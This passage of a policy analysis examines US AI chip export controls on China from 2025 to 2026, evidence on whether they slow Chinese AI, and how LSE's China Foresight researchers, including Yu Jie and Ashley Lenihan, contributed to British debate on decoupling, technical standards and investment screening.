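Policy then changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the second Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a processor built to meet the export limits. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following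 month the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Kozlowskyj (2026) reported in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s.

By then Beijing was an obstacle too. It had still not approved H200 imports in June 2026, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to a Deccan Chronicle headline (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

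That same week Washington tightened the rules again. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop Chinese users from getting round the restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Leading Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, had been training models that way.

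### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The best argument that export controls work rests on how few chips China can make. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. By his account, these would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors would produce. He considers the chip shortage the most serious threat to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

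Manufacturing is the bottleneck for Chinese chip designers. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Kennedy thinks it will not get below the 7-nanometre generation of chips without them. Analysts place SMIC at least two to three generations behind TSMC. Reportedly only 20 to 40% of the chips on an SMIC wafer work, compared with 90% at TSMC, so SMIC would need 2.25 to 4.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips of the same size. Huawei, Alibaba and smaller Chinese designers compete for this limited output. Kennedy expects the gap in AI chips to widen if Nvidia continues to improve faster.

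Those who think the controls fail point to what Chinese companies have done without American supplies. Chinese suppliers held less than 10% of the country's market for AI chips before 2022 and nearly 50% within three years, according to a commentary from Harvard Kennedy School. The commentary says the controls created an "acute sense of urgency", and warns that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and Huawei could together export a rival set of chips and software to developing countries. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and, according to the commentary, did not train it on Nvidia hardware. This conflicts with Bresnick's account, which in June 2026 still described DeepSeek as training on American hardware. But Bresnick reports that another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, has released a model trained on domestic chips.

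A different objection concerns software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has weakened enforcement, but that the controls' bigger flaw is their focus on hardware, which AI development has outgrown. Chinese institutions have tried to get more from the chips they have. For example, the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab and Huawei have worked on a network that combines different kinds of processors in separate computing centres and shares their capacity like a public utility. MERICS links such efforts partly to the American controls, although Beijing launched the wider infrastructure programme in 2021, before the controls of October 2022.

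The figures on market share and capacity are compatible because Chinese suppliers can win half of a market where the strongest foreign competitor is largely absent and still make very few chips by American standards. Beijing has helped them by telling data centre operators to buy more than half of their semiconductors from Chinese producers. The rise in market share therefore strongly suggests that China is replacing imports, but it is only weak evidence that Chinese chips have caught up.

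Liebenau was right that American pressure would speed up China's efforts. Kennedy, who is more pessimistic about the Chinese industry, calls its recent progress "a direct result of U.S. pressure since 2018". But China still needs foreign machines. By Liebenau's own test, controls work until the target can replicate the technology, and China has not yet replicated the most advanced lithography. His conclusion that all the American goals were being frustrated fits commodity chips much better than the processors used to train AI.

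He also leaves open what would happen if Washington relaxed the controls. Bresnick argues that Chinese leaders now expect the United States to cut them off at any moment, so they will keep subsidising domestic chips whatever Washington does. If he is right, the controls have already done most of the harm they could do by provoking Beijing, and lifting them would give Chinese developers better chips without making Beijing less determined to replace those chips with its own. Beijing's reluctance to approve the H200 supports his argument. He calls the controls a delaying tactic and does not expect them to stop Chinese AI altogether. He accepts that smuggling is widespread and notes that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not always need advanced chips.

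### Machine learning and the programme's other work on AI

In both versions of his argument, Liebenau wrote that European companies, along with American and Japanese ones, led in most areas of machine learning, and that China was in contention but still behind by most criteria. He first published this almost two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and repeated it a year after the launch without discussing language models.

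By late 2026 his judgement holds only for the United States. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kennedy already counted China as a peer of the United States in AI in March 2026. Kong and Li (2026) write in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that China has also moved quickly from pilot projects to using AI across its economy, though they too see lasting limits in advanced chips and the tools to make them.

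Liebenau focused on how AI is used. He argued that Chinese surveillance companies benefited from masses of data that Western firms could not easily or legally use, and that the resulting skills in machine learning and automation helped China compete in drones and self-driving vehicles. He wanted democracies to develop AI for opposite purposes, such as managing traffic instead of controlling people. He did not estimate how much computing power any of these uses requires, so his paper is of little use for judging controls on AI chips.

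LSE's publications list for China Foresight shows no other paper on chips or AI, and the programme's work on technology mentions AI mainly as an example of a field in which countries compete or might become dependent. Elsewhere in LSE IDEAS, *Has China solved AI governance?* (Ma and Chan, 2026) addresses AI more directly, examining whether governments can keep up with technologies that change faster than the rules for them.

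## Yu Jie on decoupling, and the reception in British policy debate

None of the China Foresight publications that LSE lists from the years when Yu Jie ran the programme is mainly about technology competition. She set out her views on this later, while at Chatham House, in a chapter of a November 2019 paper and in evidence to a House of Lords committee in March 2021. She did not use the word "decoupling" in either, but both help explain why the Chinese and Western economies have moved apart.

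Yu explained in the 2018 LSE profile that she looks for the domestic interests behind Chinese policy. A foreign government that sees a Chinese takeover or a subsidised factory should therefore ask who wanted it and why, rather than assume Xi Jinping ordered it. She also gives economic needs more weight than personalities. In the 2019 chapter she wrote that China's size, wealth and confidence would lead it to seek changes to international rules whoever governed the country. In 2021 she told the Lords that the Communist Party's main aim abroad, securing China's economic interests, predated Xi's rule.

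If rival groups make policy, it should change as one group or another wins, yet Yu Jie describes an aim that has stayed much the same for decades. These views are compatible if the groups all want growth and argue mostly about how to get it. Her approach is then weakest where Chinese leaders put politics ahead of growth.

### The 2019 case that technology drives the trade war

The main claim of *US–China Strategic Competition* (Schneider-Petsinger, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is that a race for technological leadership was the real cause of Donald Trump's trade war. Marianne Schneider-Petsinger argues for it in detail in the second chapter. Yu Jie wrote the fourth chapter, on technical standards, but she also put her name to the claim, which opens the paper's summary.

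Schneider-Petsinger reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations. Trump complained most about the trade deficit with China, which stood at $419 billion in goods in 2018. She thought this was the wrong measure, because it leaves out a $40 billion American surplus in services and because most economists think trade deficits depend mainly on how much a country saves and invests. She called the quarrel over China's currency a sideshow. The steel and aluminium tariffs affected only $2.8 billion of Chinese goods and mostly hurt American allies.

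The much larger tariffs of 2018, on about $250 billion of Chinese imports, followed an American investigation into how China acquires technology. The US Trade Representative complained that China restricted foreign ownership, which pressed American companies to share technology with local partners, that its licensing rules favoured the Chinese side, that hackers stole trade secrets, and that Chinese investors bought American companies to obtain their know-how. Schneider-Petsinger added that Washington feared Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to expand its high-tech industries, and worried that many new technologies have military as well as civilian uses.

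This shows that technology was central to the dispute. It is weaker evidence that Washington's motive was to keep its technological lead, because all four complaints are about unfair ways of acquiring technology, and Beijing could in principle have met them by changing its rules and stopping the theft. If Washington's aim was to stay ahead, China would be a problem even if it obeyed every rule. Later events favour this second motive. The two governments signed a trade deal in January 2020, and four months later Washington moved to cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers that used American technology. The chip controls of October 2022 then limited what China could build, regardless of how it had acquired the knowledge.

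The paper's other chapters are about what each side would lose by separating. Jue Wang argued that China's technology sector had grown through foreign collaboration and that Western companies had gained from it too. She wanted scientists and technicians to help screen foreign companies and research institutes, so that governments would not block harmless projects for political reasons. James Crabtree rejected the popular idea that countries such as Vietnam would benefit from the trade war. He expected slower growth and nervous investors to cost Asia more than it gained from factories leaving China. He cited a United Nations estimate that planned American tariffs could reduce world output by $150 billion, with about a third of the loss in the Asia-Pacific region.

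In their summary, Schneider-Petsinger and colleagues judged that a US policy leaning towards decoupling was unlikely to succeed. They advised Washington to improve its own competitiveness, agree on technology policy with like-minded countries and strengthen the international trading system. The 2021 LSE report gives much of the same advice, so the two papers differ more in how they describe the threat than in their remedies.

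### Yu Jie on technical standards

Yu Jie treats standards as a contest in which the company whose technology becomes the standard is likely to dominate its field, while its competitors bear the cost of switching. She writes that a company can win either by becoming so dominant that others adopt its technology, as Microsoft did with Windows, or by persuading an international body to approve its specification. The bodies she discusses are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

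A Chinese government programme for 2006–2020 promoted home-grown standards that contained Chinese patents. ISO and IEC jointly approved one of them, IGRS, a specification for connecting household devices. The Belt and Road Initiative gave Beijing a chance to spread others to neighbouring countries. Yu Jie wrote that Chinese companies had mostly followed the international bodies' procedures and learned them well. She thought this knowledge, more than state protection, might give them an advantage over American competitors.

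Even so, she concluded that China's ambition to be an alternative leader in standard-setting "remains unfulfilled", and blamed heavy-handed state intervention. Beijing supports national champions to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, but the closer a company is to the government, the more other countries fear that it will spy for Beijing. She also doubted that innovation could flourish for long without personal freedom. China's progress in AI since then suggests that political control has damaged other countries' trust more than it has damaged innovation.

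Yu Jie exaggerates the power of the bodies she describes. She wrote that members have a legal obligation to comply with ISO and IEC standards, but these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. WTO rules do push governments to base their technical regulations on them. The standards for 5G, her main example of the contest, also come from other bodies. Engineers write them in an industry partnership called 3GPP, and the International Telecommunication Union endorses them. Her broader conclusion has held up better, and Kennedy's findings on standards support it.

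She departs from her own method by treating "Beijing" for much of the chapter as a single actor with desires and ambitions. She says little about which ministries or companies wanted a Chinese standard and which would have preferred a foreign one.

She also thought Washington mistakenly treated technology as a fixed object that it could keep from China, when technology is always changing. In her view, this had encouraged Beijing to promote its own standards and become more self-sufficient. In 2023, Liebenau made a similar argument about chips.

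Yu Jie saw less to defend in the existing standards bodies than Watkins did in 2021. She wrote that a few rich countries had held a near-monopoly in some fields, and that Chinese alternatives would give companies and consumers more choice. If she is right, Western companies would do better to bring stronger proposals to the meetings than to keep Chinese companies out. But she also criticised Beijing's support for home-grown companies, which she said broke WTO rules, citing a subsidy of more than $100 million to the chipmaker SMIC. She added that any Chinese political espionage would probably go through high-tech companies.

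### Self-reliance and the motives of Chinese companies

On 3 March 2021 Yu Jie appeared as a Chatham House fellow before the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, which published the transcript as *The UK's security and trade relationship with China* (2021). Charles Parton of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, appeared with her. He had worked in the EU's delegation in Beijing.

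Yu Jie told peers that China's next five-year plan would aim for "internal circulation", an economy that relies more on its own supply and demand. State-owned companies had invested much of their profit abroad and would now have to bring money home. She therefore expected Chinese investment in Europe to decline gradually, whatever Britain did, and said that Beijing was not seeking a free trade agreement. This is decoupling by Chinese choice, and together with her 2019 criticism of Washington it implies that American pressure sped up an older policy, since China's programme for home-grown technology dates from 2006. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 imports in 2026 fits that account well.

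Yu Jie disagrees most sharply with Watkins about China's motives, which he thought were mainly political. She told the committee that Chinese leaders still saw prosperity as the way to guarantee the Party's survival, and that she saw no sign of the Party exporting its system of government to developed countries. A Party that needs growth has reason to bargain, and her example was the investment agreement that the EU and China had reached in principle in December 2020. She said Chinese leaders had for about 40 years used outside economic forces to bring about change at home.

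Less than three weeks after Yu Jie spoke, Beijing retaliated for EU sanctions over Xinjiang by sanctioning members of the European Parliament, and in May the Parliament froze ratification of the agreement. She had warned that the deal might not go through and that Beijing's assertive diplomacy conflicted with its need for foreign investment. But when Chinese leaders had to choose between the two, they chose the diplomacy. That choice is evidence against her reading, and Watkins's reading explains it better.

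Yu Jie and Parton also disagreed about Chinese companies. She supported the National Security and Investment Bill, then before Parliament, but wanted officials to separate purchases made for the Chinese state from ordinary business decisions. She said Chinese entrepreneurs valued consistency and were already asking whether Britain still welcomed foreign investment. Parton thought ownership was irrelevant because any Chinese company would do what the Party told it to, so he wanted officials to look at the technology for sale.

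Yu Jie and Parton were partly answering different questions. Yu Jie's distinction helps to explain why a company wants to buy, while Parton was concerned with what the Party could make the company do afterwards. A security review has to consider both, and an innocent motive is little protection if the new owner cannot refuse an order. The Newport Wafer Fab decision was mostly consistent with Parton's argument, since the government did not accuse Nexperia of acting for Beijing in its published reasons. Ownership still mattered, because ministers later accepted an American buyer.

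### Lenihan's evidence on foreign takeovers

Ashley Lenihan, who wrote about investment screening for the 2021 LSE report, gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee on 23 February 2021, almost four weeks after the report came out. According to the transcript, *The FCDO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2021), she introduced herself as a fellow of LSE's Centre for International Studies. She had already sent the committee written evidence.

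She welcomed the bill but doubted that the government had planned for the work it would create. The American screening committee, CFIUS, reportedly had 91 dedicated staff in 2016 and received 172 notifications, fewer than two per person. The British unit was to have about 100 staff for an expected 1,000 to 1,830 notifications a year, or 10 to 18 per person. It has since received more than 1,100 notifications in a year, near the bottom of the expected range.

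Lenihan therefore wanted other departments to help. The Foreign Office, for example, should name a regular contact for the screening unit, with security-cleared staff who understood investment law and stayed in the job long enough to become expert. Diplomats could also look out for unreported deals. She described how Huawei acquired technology from 3Leaf Systems, a bankrupt American company, in 2010 without notifying CFIUS. A government employee reportedly noticed on LinkedIn that one of 3Leaf's founders now worked for Huawei, and CFIUS then forced Huawei to give up the assets.

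She also gave MPs British examples, saying she was surprised that ministers had let a Chinese investor take a key role in the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station and the Chinese company Hytera buy Sepura, which supplies radio services to the emergency services. She pointed out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence agencies, which supports Parton's argument. But she wanted vetoes to be rare, and repeated her warning from the LSE report against using security powers to protect jobs or national champions.

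In her evidence to the committee, Lenihan called for "regularised feed-in from multiple Government Departments" and constant monitoring for unreported deals. The committee's July 2021 report, *Sovereignty for sale*, recommended continuous monitoring, with "regular feed-in from multiple departments". The wording is so close that it probably came from her evidence, although other witnesses made similar points, including Michael Formosa, a defence consultant who appeared beside her.

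In the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Government response to the Committee's Third Report* (2021), ministers agreed that monitoring should be a key part of the new system and said the Foreign Office had set up a dedicated team to support the screening unit. They rejected the committee's proposal that 10% of the unit's staff come from the Foreign Office. Lenihan's advice resembles the policy on monitoring and on the Foreign Office team, but the response does not mention her, LSE IDEAS or China Foresight, and officials may already have planned both.

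The LSE report cannot have been the origin of the policy of separating security from wider economic interests, because the committee had recommended a clear distinction on 19 January 2021, eight days before the report appeared. The business minister, Nadhim Zahawi, replied on 22 February, the day before Lenihan testified. In his letter, printed in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Striking the balance* (2021), he said the government had repeatedly emphasised that the reforms were "solely about national security". He also described earlier public consultations and extensive talks with Britain's Five Eyes allies. Lenihan's written evidence might have influenced the MPs before January, but that influence would have come from her own research rather than from anything China Foresight published.

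### The "strategic void" report and later inquiries

China Foresight's most direct documented contact with Parliament came before its technology papers. In 2017 Yu Jie, then head of the programme, gave evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee on Britain's relations with China. She told LSE that, at 31, she was the youngest expert to do so since 1945. She also briefed the Cabinet Office on how Brexit would affect those relations. When she addressed the Lords in 2021, neither she nor anyone else at the session mentioned China Foresight or its recent report.

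She and Parton were the first witnesses in the Lords committee inquiry that led to *The UK and China's security and trade relationship: A strategic void* (2021). According to UK Parliament's *Government must publish a clear and coherent strategy* (2021), peers regretted that the government's approach was ambiguous and called for a written strategy for balancing trade with China against security.

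Other universities had more visible roles. SOAS (2021), a London university, announced that its lecturer Yuka Kobayashi had been the committee's specialist adviser and that peers had quoted her colleague Steve Tsang throughout the report. ELAC, an Oxford research institute, reported in *UK-China Relations* (2021) that the committee had cited its written evidence. A web search for the Lords report and China Foresight found no citation of the programme, though the report's text or footnotes may still contain one.

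The government replied to the Lords on 23 November 2021. According to Forces News, it promised to work with international partners so that new rules and standards in emerging technology would allow "freedom and democracy to survive and thrive". Watkins had recommended something similar in January, but so had many others, including Chatham House, which called for common technology policies among like-minded countries in 2019. Nothing in the quoted reply links the promise to either paper. Peers were still dissatisfied and wrote to ministers again in January 2022, then debated the report that October.

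The programme has little visible presence in more recent parliamentary work on China. Witnesses on China before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) included Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong, and the journalist Isabel Hilton. In 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee held an inquiry into China and the British economy. Its *China and the UK economy* (2026) lists analysts from MERICS and the European Council on Foreign Relations among the witnesses on 19 May, but nobody from LSE IDEAS. On a separate panel that day, Ron Black, a former head of the chip designer Imagination Technologies, described systemic failures in the investment-screening system that Lenihan had welcomed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026). The committee also heard from business groups on 21 April and questioned a minister and two officials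 on 30 June.

Witness lists do not show what officials read or whom they consulted in private. Ministers described the government's largest recent review of its China policy, the China audit, in a statement of 24 June 2025, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *China audit*. They said the audit had informed the defence review and the national security strategy and had steered trade and industrial policy, but that most of its detail could not be disclosed without harming the national interest. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of China Foresight's work reached the people who wrote the audit.
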